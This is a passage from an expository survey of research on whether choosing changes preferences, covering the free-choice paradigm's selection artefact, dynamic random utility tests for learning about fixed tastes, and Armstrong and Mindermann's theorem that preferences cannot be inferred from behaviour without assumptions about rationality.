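This happens because the researcher uses people's choices to sort the posters into chosen and rejected, and the choices contain information about true values that the first ratings missed. If people had chosen by tossing a coin, the expected spread would be zero. *When Flexibility Is Stable*, a study of preferences for smells, reports that Sagarin and Skowronski made this point in reply to an early version of the argument. How randomly people choose between two items they rated alike is an empirical question.

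Brehm had a control group that rated the items twice without choosing, but this did not solve the problem because he left out participants who chose the item they had first rated lower, as about a quarter of people do in such experiments. The control group still included people who would have chosen that way, so the two groups had different preferences from the start.

A similar problem affects an experiment by Egan, Santos and Bloom (2007) with four-year-old children and capuchin monkeys. The experimenters found three items that a child seemed to like equally, let the child choose between the first two, and then offered the rejected item against the third. Children took the rejected item only 37% of the time, compared with 53% when the experimenter had given them the first item. Egan and colleagues inferred that rejecting an item made the children like it less. But suppose each child has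 a slight, fixed preference among items A, B and C, with all six orders equally likely. If a child picks A over B, only the orders ABC, ACB and CAB remain possible, and the child prefers C to B in two of them. So if preferences are fixed, children should still take B only about a third of the time.

Chen and Risen's explanation also accounts for why the spread is larger after a difficult choice than after an easy one, which seemed to favour dissonance because difficult choices should cause more discomfort. When one item has a much higher first rating, nearly everyone picks it, so the choice adds little information. In *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, Izuma and Murayama (2013) simulated people with fixed preferences and found a clear spread after difficult choices and almost none after easy ones.

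Chen and Risen also offered a proof that fixed preferences must produce a positive spread if ratings and choices reflect them imperfectly. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015) showed that this is true when the two first ratings are equal, but can be false when they differ. Suppose A is really worth 6 and B is worth 5 to someone who first rates them 7 and 4. The second ratings tend to move back towards the true values, which reduces the gap from 3 to 1. The spread is then −2 if the person chooses A and 2 if they choose B. If 80% of such people choose A, the average spread is 0.8 × (−2) + 0.2 × 2 = −1.2.

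Alós-Ferrer and Shi conclude that the older experiments are still informative as a whole. If those experiments had measured only noise, some should have produced negative spreads, unless researchers left such results unpublished. This argument depends on how far apart the first ratings were and on the rating scale. It is therefore safer to measure how much spread a given experiment produces without any effect of choosing.

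### Choosing after both rankings

Chen and Risen did this by changing the order of the steps. They asked 80 people to rank 15 postcard-sized art prints twice, and to choose between the two prints they had first ranked 7th and 9th. Half, selected at random, made this choice after the first ranking and before the second. The other half made it after the second ranking and did not know it was coming, so it could not have affected how they ranked the prints.

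In the first experiment, participants made twelve choices and knew that they would receive only one of the posters they chose. Chen and Risen thought that this might have caused too little dissonance. In the second experiment, 100 new participants expected to receive the poster they picked from the 7th and 9th prints. The average spreads, in places moved in the ranking, were:

| | Choice between the rankings | Choice after both rankings | Difference |
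|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 2.20 | 1.75 | 0.45 (p > 0.50) |
| Second experiment | 1.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 (p = 0.06) |

The late choosers had a clear spread in both experiments. The prints they would later choose had already moved up relative to the ones they would reject. In the first experiment, this shift accounts for most of the spread among the early choosers, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. In the second, it accounts for about half.

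Chen and Risen also analysed the first experiment using Brehm's method. They kept only the early choosers who picked their 7th-ranked print and compared them with all the late choosers. For these early choosers, the 7th print gained an average of 1.36 places on the 9th, while for the late choosers it lost 0.10. The difference was statistically significant, so a researcher using Brehm's method would have reported that choosing changed people's preferences.

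The late-choice control does not show that preferences stayed fixed between the rankings. If people's liking for the prints drifted from minute to minute, their second ranking would agree better with a choice made soon afterwards, and the late choosers would still show a spread. Chen and Risen tried to rule out drift as the only explanation for the changes. They reasoned that if rankings measured drifting preferences perfectly, the first ranking would not help to predict a choice once the second was known. They concluded that it did help, but their counts do not support this. Of the 31 late choosers who ranked the original 7th print higher both times, 3 chose the other print. Of the 9 who reversed the order in their second ranking, 1 chose against the new order. People went against their latest ranking about one time in ten, whether or not the first ranking agreed with it. Whether preferences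 drifted or stayed fixed, the choice did not cause the late choosers' spread.

### Choices made blind

Another way to remove the artefact is to make sure the choice cannot reflect people's existing preferences. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people how happy they would be to spend a holiday at each of 80 destinations. They then told the participants that the names of two destinations would flash on a screen too briefly to see consciously, and asked them to choose the left or the right one. In fact, only strings of symbols appeared. After each choice, the computer revealed a pair of destinations and marked the one the participant had supposedly chosen. In most pairs, the participant had rated the two destinations equally.

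When the participants rated the destinations again, their ratings of the "chosen" ones had risen (p < 0.03) and their ratings of the rejected ones had not changed. In two further experiments, with 19 and 20 people, the computer openly made the choice and the participants only pressed a button to show which destination it had picked. Neither rating changed significantly. (The second of these experiments also displayed the symbols, in case their resemblance to censored swear words had affected people's feelings about the choice.)

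Selection cannot explain the result of the blind choices, because participants' tastes had no influence on which destination was on which side. But the evidence is modest, because the groups were small, all the choices were hypothetical, and the difference between the changes for chosen and rejected destinations was only marginally significant (p < 0.10). Participants may also have raised a rating to appear consistent with their choice. The experiments in which the computer chose do not rule this out, because those participants had made no choice of their own.

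### How large the remaining effect is

Izuma and Murayama combined four studies that dealt with the artefact and estimated an effect of d = 0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.42. Here d is the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies found d = 0.61 without correcting for the artefact.

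The best estimate now comes from Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*. They combined 43 studies with artefact-free designs and a total of 2,191 participants, and found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no evidence that it came from selective publication. Chen and Risen's second experiment agrees well with this estimate. The difference in spread was 1.00 places in the ranking, which corresponds to an effect of 0.38. This result narrowly missed statistical significance, but an experiment of that size has only about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.40.

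A combined estimate depends on the corrections in the individual studies, and these can be hard to get right. Izuma and Murayama discuss an experiment that took two equally rated items and paired one with a better item and the other with a worse one. Most people would then reject the first and choose the second, without ever comparing them directly. But the researchers left out cases in which people chose otherwise, which reintroduced some selection bias. An effect remained when they included every case, though that analysis could not measure its size. In another study, the same participants made choices on the first day and again three years later, after the second rating, with the later choices serving as the control. If the later choices were more or less noisy than those on the first day, as they may have been, the amount of artefact would differ between the two conditions.

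### A test with money

In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) used a preregistered experiment with lotteries that paid real money to test whether choosing an option is enough to make people choose it again. One lottery, for example, had a 0.32 chance of paying £4.70 and paid £1.50 otherwise. Some participants first saw it next to a plainly worse lottery, such as one with a 0.27 chance of the £4.70, so they chose it. Others saw it next to a plainly better one and rejected it. Everyone then chose between the original lottery and a new one that was neither plainly better nor plainly worse, such as a 0.38 chance of £3.70 and £1.70 otherwise.

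Each participant did this with eight original lotteries. Among the 586 people who always took the plainly better option, those who had chosen the original lotteries picked them again an average of 6.05 times out of eight, while those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times. A separate group that had not seen the original lotteries before picked them 6.06 times.

This is good evidence that merely choosing an option does not make people more likely to choose it later, at least with lotteries. It is weaker evidence against the free-choice effect. Choosing a plainly better lottery involves no sacrifice, so dissonance theory predicts no change. People also learn nothing about themselves from such a choice, since anyone who prefers more money would make it. And because the lotteries had exact prizes and probabilities, people had less room to reinterpret them than they would a holiday in Greece.

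Alós-Ferrer and Granic also question whether ratings are a good substitute for choices. The 48 participants in *Computational modeling of choice-induced preference change* rated items they had chosen often no higher than items they had chosen less often. A change in ratings after a choice may therefore not lead to a change in later choices.

### A change of taste or an inference about it

Sharot and colleagues accept that both of the old theories fit their results. According to dissonance theory, participants felt uneasy about committing to one of two destinations they liked equally, and removed the unease by coming to like the one they chose more. According to self-perception theory, they took their choice as a sign that they had preferred that destination all along. When the computer chose, they had no commitment to justify, and the choice was not evidence of what they preferred.

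Alós-Ferrer and Granic illustrate the second theory with a shopper who isn't sure whether she likes a brand of shampoo but remembers buying it before. She has forgotten that it was on special offer, so she infers that she had a good reason and buys it again. She has changed her belief about her taste, which may itself be the same as before. People do seem to make such inferences. *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time* describes an experiment in which people chose a favourite jam and the experimenters secretly switched it for another. The participants then gave reasons for a choice they had not made. This shows that people can misread their reasons, but it doesn't show that their liking for either jam stayed the same.

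Other experiments on dissonance do not settle the question. In the *induced-compliance* experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and researchers measure whether their opinion moves towards what they wrote. *A multilab replication of the induced-compliance paradigm of cognitive dissonance* (2024) cast doubt on whether this experiment provides robust evidence for dissonance. This weakens the general case for Festinger's theory but does not favour Bem's, which predicts a similar change of opinion.

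A third explanation is that people revise their preferences while they are deciding. *Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) gives the example of someone who rates a chocolate bar and an orange equally because both taste good. When she has to choose, she can't decide by taste, so she thinks about health and takes the orange. She is still thinking about health when she rates them again, and she rates the orange higher. This resembles Dietrich and List's example of the two cakes, in which different properties matter to a person at different times, and it is just as hard to say whether her preferences have changed.

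Lee and Pezzulo used data from 457 people who had rated snacks for pleasure, nutrition and overall value. They simulated choices in which evidence about two snacks builds up until it favours one strongly enough. The simulation reproduced the larger spread seen in the data between snacks with different strengths when it treated pleasure and nutrition separately, but not when it used only overall value. Lee and Pezzulo conclude that dissonance is not needed to explain the spread. However, their simulations with separate attributes gave an average spread of 0.23 for difficult choices, compared with 0.08 in the data. Lee and Pezzulo also assume that people's later ratings resemble the values they arrived at while choosing. Deliberation cannot explain the blind choices, because those participants had no destinations to think about until after they had chosen.

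Lee and Pezzulo also cite an analysis of earlier studies in which people's choices agreed better with their second ratings than with their first. If the spread were only an artefact of equally noisy ratings, both sets of ratings should agree with the choices equally well. But people may rate more accurately with practice, which would produce the same result even if choosing had no effect.

What the participants rated also matters. Sharot and colleagues asked people to predict how happy a holiday would make them. A higher rating for Greece therefore means that someone expects to enjoy it more, which can happen even if how much she would enjoy it hasn't changed. Chen and Risen's participants had the prints in front of them, so their rankings were closer to measuring how much they liked each one.

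Telling people that their blind choices had been meaningless would help separate the two theories. After the second rating, the experimenter could explain that the screen had shown only symbols and then ask for a third rating. Participants who had raised their rating of Greece because they thought they had unconsciously preferred it would no longer have a reason for the higher rating. Participants who had come to like the idea of Greece more would have no new reason to like it less. The test assumes that people give up an inference once they learn that the evidence for it was false. Someone who had meanwhile thought of other reasons to visit Greece might keep her higher rating even though it began as a mistake about herself.

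## Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki's test for learning about fixed tastes

The experiments on music and on blind choices had people rate how much they liked things. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, asked what choices alone can show about whether people are learning about fixed tastes. One round of choices shows nothing about this. Several rounds can rule learning out, because a rational learner cannot expect her opinion to move in a particular direction.

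### What the analyst sees

Suppose that 1,000 people join a gym and choose either climbing or yoga for each month. Between the first month and the second, the gym holds an open day at which every member tries both. An analyst sees only how many people make each choice:

| First month | Climbing in the second month | Yoga in the second month |
|---|---|---|
| 600 choose climbing | 420 (70%) | 180 (30%) |
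| 400 choose yoga | 180 (45%) | 220 (55%) |

In Frick and colleagues' model, each member knows her own utilities and picks the option with the highest utility. Her choices look random to the analyst, who does not see those utilities. Former climbers choose climbing more often than other members in the second month only because preferences partly persist, as in the town where two types of shopper bought orange juice.

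In the most general version of the model, utilities can change in any way from one period to the next, but the model still makes testable predictions. Suppose that two shops have the same kind of customers. In one, 80% buy ordinary milk and 20% buy an organic brand. The other shop also stocks a second organic brand for a week. There, 80% still buy ordinary milk, 15% buy one organic brand and 5% buy the other. The extra brand has drawn nobody away from ordinary milk, so the buyers of ordinary milk are the same mix of people in both shops. If both shops sell the same two brands the following week, the model predicts that these buyers will divide between the brands in the same proportions in each shop. If they do not, seeing the extra brand must have changed what some of them wanted, which the model does not allow.

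A narrower version adds foresight. People do not know exactly how their utilities will change, but they know the probabilities and plan accordingly. The value of consuming z now and choosing from the menu A next period is

Uₜ(z, A) = uₜ(z) + δₜ · E[ the highest Uₜ₊₁ available in A | information at t ].

Here uₜ(z) is the utility of consuming z in period t, δₜ is the weight on the future, and E[... | information at t] is an average over what may happen, given what the person knows at t. A gym member with foresight might know, for example, that she usually tires of a sport after a month.

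Learning is a special case of the version with foresight. The person has a fixed utility function ũ that she does not know, and her present utility is her best estimate of it:

uₜ = E[ũ | information at t].

A single month's choices can't distinguish the two versions. If 600 members choose climbing, they may have a taste for it this month, or they may expect to discover that they have always had one.

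### Why a learner cannot expect to change her mind

Suppose Dora does not know how well climbing suits her. She thinks a month of climbing is equally likely to be worth 3 more to her than a month of yoga, or 1 less. Her estimate of climbing's advantage is therefore 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1, and she chooses climbing. She will learn which is true at the open day, so her estimate will become either 3 or −1. The average of these is 1, her current estimate.

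Her estimate cannot be certain to become −1. If she knew that the open day would convince her that yoga was better, she would already have reason to think so. In symbols, for any option,

E[uₜ₊₁ | information at t] = E[ũ | information at t] = uₜ,

because averaging over everything she might find out brings her back to what she thinks now. This is the *martingale property*: a rational learner's expected future estimate equals her present estimate. (AI researchers have used the same property as a condition on systems that learn what people value.)

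A real change of taste does not have to follow this rule. Suppose Carl enjoys climbing while it is new. Its advantage over yoga is 1 for him this month, and he knows it will be −1 next month. He has nothing to learn, and he can foresee that he will prefer yoga.

### Committing to two months in advance

The first test turns this difference into a choice. Suppose that the gym sells binding two-month contracts. Let a₀ be the advantage of climbing this month and E[a₁] its expected advantage next month. With a weight δ on next month, the contracts have these values, measured against yoga in both months:

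| Contract | Value | Dora (δ = 1) | Carl (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing, then climbing | a₀ + δE[a₁] | 2 | 0 |
| Climbing, then yoga | a₀ | 1 | 1 |
| Yoga, then climbing | δE[a₁] | 1 | −1 |
| Yoga, then yoga | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Carl signs up for climbing followed by yoga, which neither Dora nor any other learner would do. Climbing followed by yoga is better than two months of yoga only if a₀ is positive, and better than two months of climbing only if E[a₁] is negative. For a learner, a₀ equals E[a₁], so both conditions can't hold. This is true for any positive δ, so the analyst doesn't need to know how patient people are.

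The test requires a binding contract. If Dora could take climbing now and choose freely next month, that would be worth 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 to her, more than any of the contracts, and half the time she would then switch to yoga. Learners often switch when they can choose freely, even though they never commit to switching while both constant options are available.

Frick and colleagues prove that the condition is also sufficient. Suppose a population fits the model with foresight, and everyone always ranks some pair of options the same way, such as more money over less. If nobody chooses "x now, y later" when "x both times" and "y both times" are also available, the population's choices fit learning about fixed tastes.

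In this theorem, x and y can be lotteries, which can reveal changes in taste that sure outcomes miss. Suppose that, compared with nothing, climbing is worth 10 to Eva this month and a café voucher is worth 6. She expects climbing to be worth only 7 next month and the voucher still 6. She prefers climbing in both months, so a contract that combines the two does not tempt her. But a 0.8 chance of climbing is worth 8 now and only 5.6 next month. She would therefore sign up for that chance this month and the voucher next month, which a learner would not do. If climbing and the voucher both lost 30% of their value, no contract would reveal it, because Eva would behave like someone with stable tastes who cared less about next month.

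Noise is a greater difficulty, because the test assumes that a person with fixed tastes never makes certain choices. If Dora chose among the four contracts by the logit rule with a divisor of 1, she would sign up for climbing followed by yoga about 20% of the time. An analyst who took every such contract as proof of a changed taste would often be wrong.

Economists commonly add random terms of this kind to every action, and Frick and colleagues show that the result can conflict with foresight. They imagine a student with offers from two PhD programmes who can commit before the visit days or decide afterwards. A student with foresight waits, because she loses nothing by it and may learn something. In the standard model with independent random terms, she commits early more than half the time. The model treats the random terms as benefits she receives when she decides, so she wants to decide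 sooner.

### Offering the same choice again

Few gyms sell such contracts, but the second test needs only repeated choices. If some people chose x when y was available, and the analyst later offers them x and y again, some of them must still choose x. Frick and colleagues call this *consumption inertia*.

The reason is again the martingale property. Everyone who chose climbing expected it to be better than yoga. If they all came to expect it to be worse, their estimates would have moved in a direction they could have foreseen. At the gym, 420 of the 600 climbers choose climbing again, so the test does not rule out learning.

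It also would not have done so if only 60 of them had. Suppose each climber began with an estimate of 1, and the open day changed it to 19 with probability 0.1 and to −1 with probability 0.9. The average estimate is still 1.9 − 0.9 = 1, as the martingale property requires. Strack and Taubinsky's test of revised plans had the same weakness for the same reason.

The later choice must be between just two options. Suppose a member knows she will love either climbing or yoga and dislike the other, but not which. The one she loves is worth 10 and the other 0, while swimming is worth 6 in either case. She starts with swimming, because climbing and yoga are each worth only 5 on average. Once she knows her taste, she will never choose swimming when all three are available. But if the gym offers only swimming and yoga, she will choose swimming if she turns out to dislike yoga.

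Frick and colleagues state that, for choices made one period at a time, a population that passes this test can always be represented as learning. As stated, the claim appears to have exceptions. Suppose that, compared with staying at home, climbing is worth 2 and yoga 1 to everyone. Next month, half of the members will still have these values, but the other half will value climbing at 1 and yoga at 4. The population passes the test because the half whose values stay the same would repeat any earlier choice. But a learner's later estimates must average out to her present ones, and values in the ratio 2 to 1 cannot be an average of values in that ratio and values in the ratio 1 to 4, whatever their scale. The contracts would reveal this change. Next month climbing will be worth 1.5 on average and yoga 2.5, so everyone would sign up for climbing this month and yoga next month.

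### Lasting tastes

Learning is easy to confuse with what Frick and colleagues call *consumption persistence*. This means that people who chose x before are at least as likely to choose x now as people who chose something else, if the present menu contains nothing new. At the gym, 70% of former climbers choose climbing, compared with 45% of the others. Frick and colleagues prove that this pattern, if it holds for every such menu, is equivalent to a kind of lasting taste, in which a person's present utility function is more likely to be close to a given one if she had that one before than if she had a different one.

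Learning does not imply this pattern. Suppose the climbers' estimates change from 1 to 19 or −1, as above, and the yoga group's estimates change from −1 to −19 with probability 0.1 and to 1 with probability 0.9. Everyone is learning about a fixed taste, yet in the second month 10% of the climbers and 90% of the yoga group choose climbing.

Consumption persistence does not imply learning either. If every member stops liking climbing, the share choosing it is 0% among both former climbers and everyone else. The data satisfy consumption persistence because former climbers are no less likely than the others to choose climbing. But learning cannot explain the data, because no former climber chooses climbing again.

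The numbers in the gym's table fit both changing tastes and learning about fixed tastes. Suppose members' tastes change, so that each month a member keeps her old taste with probability 0.25 and otherwise draws a new one, which favours climbing with probability 0.6. Then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 70% of the climbers choose climbing again, and 0.75 × 0.6 = 45% of the yoga group switch to it. The same percentages arise if members are learning about fixed tastes, with the climbers' estimates changing from 1 to about 1.86 or −1, and the yoga group's from −1 to about −2.64 or 1.

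### Assumptions and data

Both tests assume that people update their estimates rationally and start with the right probabilities. Suppose the gym's advertisements had convinced 600 people that climbing would suit them, when in fact all 600 preferred yoga. After the open day, they would all switch to yoga and fail the second test, even though they had only learned about tastes that stayed the same. Failing a test therefore rules out this kind of rational learning but does not show that tastes changed.

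The basic model also assumes that people's choices do not affect what they find out. This holds for the gym's open day, where everyone tries both activities, but not for the fruit and music experiments, where participants learned only about what they chose. When people learn from their choices, they may choose something for the information alone. For example, a gym member might book a single dull session with a trainer to find out which sport suits her.

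The basic model leaves out habit for a similar reason, since habit makes present utilities depend on past choices. An earlier version of Frick and colleagues' paper extends the model to cover both habit and learning from experience by recording what people consumed as well as what they chose. Their slides for a talk on the paper state a condition that suggests how to look for these effects. Suppose some members choose a lottery that assigns them to climbing or yoga. Both groups made the same choice, so they should have the same mixture of tastes. If their later choices differ, the activity they were assigned has changed them, but the comparison does not show whether it changed what they like or what they know.

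In *Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences*, Pramanik (2026) considers preferences that respond to what an observer can infer from past behaviour. For example, investors' trades may reveal the mood of the market, which then affects how investors feel about risk. Pramanik proves that if this feedback shows up in people's choices, no standard dynamic random utility model fits those choices.

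Finally, the theorems assume that the analyst knows the exact frequency of every choice from every menu after every history. In practice, people's earlier choices can limit which later choices the analyst observes. Frick and colleagues give the example of parents choosing between two schools, of which only the first has a cheap after-school programme. Parents who choose the first school always have that programme available, so the analyst cannot see what they would do without it. The analyst cannot infer this from parents who choose the second school, because they may want different things. But if the first school allocates places by lottery, some of the parents who wanted it will end up at the second school, where the analyst can see what they choose without the programme.

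Laboratory experiments can come closest to meeting these requirements, because the experimenter can randomise menus, sell binding contracts and give everyone the same information. School lotteries provide some of the variation in menus, but a child's experience of a school may change what the parents know or want. Shops' records of brand choice cover many people over a long time, but they contain few binding commitments, and shoppers learn about the brands they buy and may form habits.

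In *Dynamic and Stochastic Rational Behavior*, Kashaev, Aguiar and colleagues (2023) test the general idea of changing utilities with less data, using only a limited set of menus and a few periods. They allow each person's utility function to change freely, but assume that the mixture of utility functions in the population does not depend on which menus people face. In an experiment where people repeatedly chose among lotteries, changing utility functions could explain the choices but fixed ones could not. This supports the view that people's rankings changed, whether through learning, changes of taste or errors in evaluating the lotteries. They also note that the model places no restriction on a single person's series of choices. It becomes testable when the analyst compares many people who face different menus.

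### A change of taste that looks like learning

A population can meet all these assumptions and pass both tests even though its tastes change. Suppose Gwen always knows exactly how much she likes climbing and yoga, but her liking for climbing changes over time. Each month, the amount by which she prefers climbing to yoga rises or falls by 2 with equal probability. It is 1 now, so it will be 3 or −1 next month. The same numbers described Dora's estimate before and after the open day, so Gwen and Dora would sign the same contracts and make each monthly choice with the same probabilities.

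The match also holds over more than two months. If Gwen's tastes drift without a predictable trend until some last month T, her utility in any earlier month is the expected value of her utility in month T. The analyst can treat her final taste as the fixed ũ and her earlier tastes as estimates of it. Pramanik writes that the martingale property distinguishes changes in belief about a fixed utility from real changes in preference, but it does so only when tastes change in a partly predictable direction, as Carl's did.

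More data could distinguish Gwen from Dora. Suppose the gym cancels the open day for a random half of its members. If the members are like Dora and have no other source of information, those who miss the open day will all choose as they did before, while some of those who attend will switch. If they are like Gwen, the open day will make no difference. The identifying assumption is that trying a sport for a day tells people how much they like it without changing how much they like it.

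### Learning about the world at the same time

So far, Dora learns only about her own taste. Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, extends the model to people whose tastes and beliefs about the world can both change. The analyst in this model sees what happened as well as what people chose, and so can check whether their beliefs were correct, which would be impossible from choices alone.

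One of Duraj's examples is an employer who decides whether to hire candidates from two groups. After each hire, the analyst learns whether the job went well. Suppose it goes well half the time for both groups, but the employer turns down a candidate from the second group. He may falsely believe that such candidates succeed only 40% of the time. If he values a success at 12 and a failure at −10, hiring is then worth 0.4 × 12 − 0.6 × 10 = −1.2 to him. Or he may have a taste for discrimination. He may know that the chance is 50% but value a success by someone from this group at only 9, so that hiring is worth 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 10 = −0.5. Duraj shows that either the false belief or the taste would lead to a lower hiring rate for the second group, and that both together would produce a gap at least as large, so the analyst can't tell them apart from the hiring rate alone.

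Duraj's general method uses choices from many menus. For example, the analyst could offer each employer a choice between £10 if the candidate succeeds and a 45% chance of £10. The first employer would take the 45% chance, and the second would bet on the candidate. The analyst can then compare the beliefs these choices reveal with how often candidates succeed. This requires £10 to be worth the same to the employer whether or not the candidate succeeds. Tsakas's proxy method avoids this kind of assumption.

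Duraj also describes a student who is learning which careers she would like while her beliefs about the job market change. At some point in her degree she knows her taste, and after that only her beliefs change. An analyst who sees only one round of choices cannot distinguish a student who is learning about a fixed taste from one whose taste is changing, but Duraj shows how to do so with choices over several years. The analyst can also use those choices to tell when a learner knows her taste and to compare how fast two people learn.

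### What a finite record leaves open

These results use exact probabilities, but an analyst observes only a limited number of choices. If none of the 600 climbers had chosen climbing again, that would be strong evidence against learning, but it would not quite rule it out. Each climber might still have had a small chance of choosing climbing, up to about 0.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. A learner whose estimate started at 1 and fell to −1 in 99.5% of cases would need it to rise to 399 in the other 0.5%.

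Few people would believe in news that good, so an analyst can make the test stricter with an identifying assumption that limits how far estimates can rise. If no estimate can rise to more than ten times its present value, each climber must have at least a 10% chance of still preferring climbing. Otherwise, her average estimate after the open day would be below her present one.

*Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (Deb and Renou, 2021) studies a much smaller kind of record, in which a few people each choose between the same two options a few times. The analyst knows neither their preferences nor their information. Suppose two doctors look at the same scans each month and decide whether a patient's knee has healed enough for climbing. Dr Allen allows climbing if she thinks the probability that the knee has healed is above 0.4, and Dr Brandt if he thinks it is above 0.7. They share all their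 information, so they always agree on the probability.

Under the model, if Allen says yes and Brandt says no in one month, they cannot give the opposite answers in another. Allen's answers would mean that the probability had fallen between the two months, and Brandt's would mean that it had risen. Deb and Renou prove that the model can explain any such record that has no pair of months like this.

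They also prove that it can do so with a state of the world that never changes. Suppose that in the first month only Allen says yes, in the second both say yes and in the third both say no. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3 that the knee has healed would explain these answers. The knee may have healed before the patient injured it again, or it may never have healed and the second scan was misleading. A second scan four times as likely to come from a healed knee as from an injured one would raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.8. A third scan about nine times as likely to come from an injured knee as from a healed one would then lower it to 0.3. An analyst who sees only the doctors' answers cannot tell which happened. The analyst also cannot test whether the doctors used Bayes's rule, because some sequence of scans would have led Bayesian doctors to any probabilities that fit the record.

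If each doctor has private information that can relate to the other's in any way, the model can explain any answers. In an intermediate case, both doctors' information always points in the same direction but may differ in strength. The model can then still explain any answers if the state changes over time. If the state is fixed, the model rules out only a month in which one doctor changes from yes to no while the other changes from no to yes.

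A contradiction requires two people, so one person's record cannot produce one. Suppose the unknown state is whether climbing or yoga suits Dora better. Her choices fit a fixed answer that she is still trying to discover, however often she switches between them.

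## Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem on inferring preferences

Dora's choices fitted a fixed taste because the analyst did not know what information she had. But the analyst assumed that she always picks whatever she currently thinks is best. Real people also make systematic mistakes, such as overestimating their own self-control. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can infer about a person's preferences from their behaviour without knowing how rational they are. They concluded that the observer can infer nothing without further assumptions, because any behaviour fits any preferences. Computer scientists use the term *no-free-lunch theorem* for a result showing that no method can succeed without assumptions about the problem.

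### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Someone has to supply the reward function, which gives a number for each action in each situation. This is easy for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but hard for driving a car or cleaning a table. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, an algorithm instead looks for a reward function that would make the observed actions of people doing the task good ones. The largest published application, according to Rawat and Rust's *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh time, distance, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of the recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

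Most of these methods assume that people take the best action or follow the logit rule, but even then behaviour does not fully determine the reward function. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the best action the same. Rawat and Rust give a more troubling example, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. This reward function perfectly reproduces any logit chooser's behaviour, whatever the person wanted. More data can reduce this kind of ambiguity. If the observer sees the same person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, the rewards are identified up to a constant. Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity is worse because it can remain however many environments the observer sees.

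### A person as a planner and a reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The reward function gives each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner, which contains the person's beliefs, biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule for which action the person takes in each situation. The observer sees only the policy, π = p(R). To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer knows the entire policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise. They call a pair (p, R) *compatible* with the policy if p(R) = π.

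Suppose Omar chooses between fruit and cake twice a day, and always has fruit after lunch and cake after dinner. The first part of the theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π.

To prove that every reward function R is compatible with π, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π. If Omar had this planner, he would have fruit after lunch and cake after dinner no matter what he liked. The second part of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so, which is true by definition. Omar's policy therefore rules out planners that could never produce it, but it rules out no reward functions.

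Three compatible pairs are especially easy to build:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows Omar's policy whatever the rewards | 0 for everything |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Omar does, 0 for anything else |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Omar does, 0 for anything else |

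In these pairs, Omar wants nothing, gets exactly what he wants, or always does the worst thing he can. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. More sensible pairs also fit his behavior. Omar may prefer fruit at both meals but give in to temptation when he is tired, or he may prefer cake at both meals but eat fruit at lunch to impress his colleagues. Someone who wanted to help him would offer fruit after dinner in the first case and cake after lunch in the second.

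To measure how badly a helper could do, let V(π, R) be the total reward that policy π can expect to earn according to R, and V*(R) the most that any policy can earn. The *regret* of π is the difference, V*(R) − V(π, R). Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved a bound for machines that receive corrupted rewards, and Armstrong and Mindermann apply it here. For any policy π the helper follows,

max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R).

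We can see why by comparing a reward function R with its negative. The helper's regrets under the two add up to

V*(R) − V(π, R) + V*(−R) + V(π, R) = V*(R) + V*(−R).

The best policy for −R is the worst policy for R, so this sum is the gap between the best and worst policies under R. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half the gap. If a helper chooses a single dessert for Omar, the wrong choice can have a regret of up to 2, since rewards run from −1 to 1. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1 in the worst case, and no rule does better. A helper who thinks some reward functions are more likely than others may expect to do much better, but the theorem gives him no grounds for thinking some are more likely.

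### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Scientists face a similar problem when they draw a curve through a set of points, because infinitely many curves fit. They usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. A common measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. It seems natural to hope that the true planner and reward function are the simplest pair that fits.

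Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are not. A program that produces a compatible pair can be short only if the policy is simple, because adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward function" turns it into a program for the policy. In the other direction, adding "ignore the rewards and do this" turns a program for the policy into one for the indifferent planner with zero reward. In symbols, for any compatible pair,

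K(indifferent planner, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₁ ≤ K(p, R) + c₁ + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the lengths of the added instructions. The indifferent pair is therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits. Similar instructions produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs.

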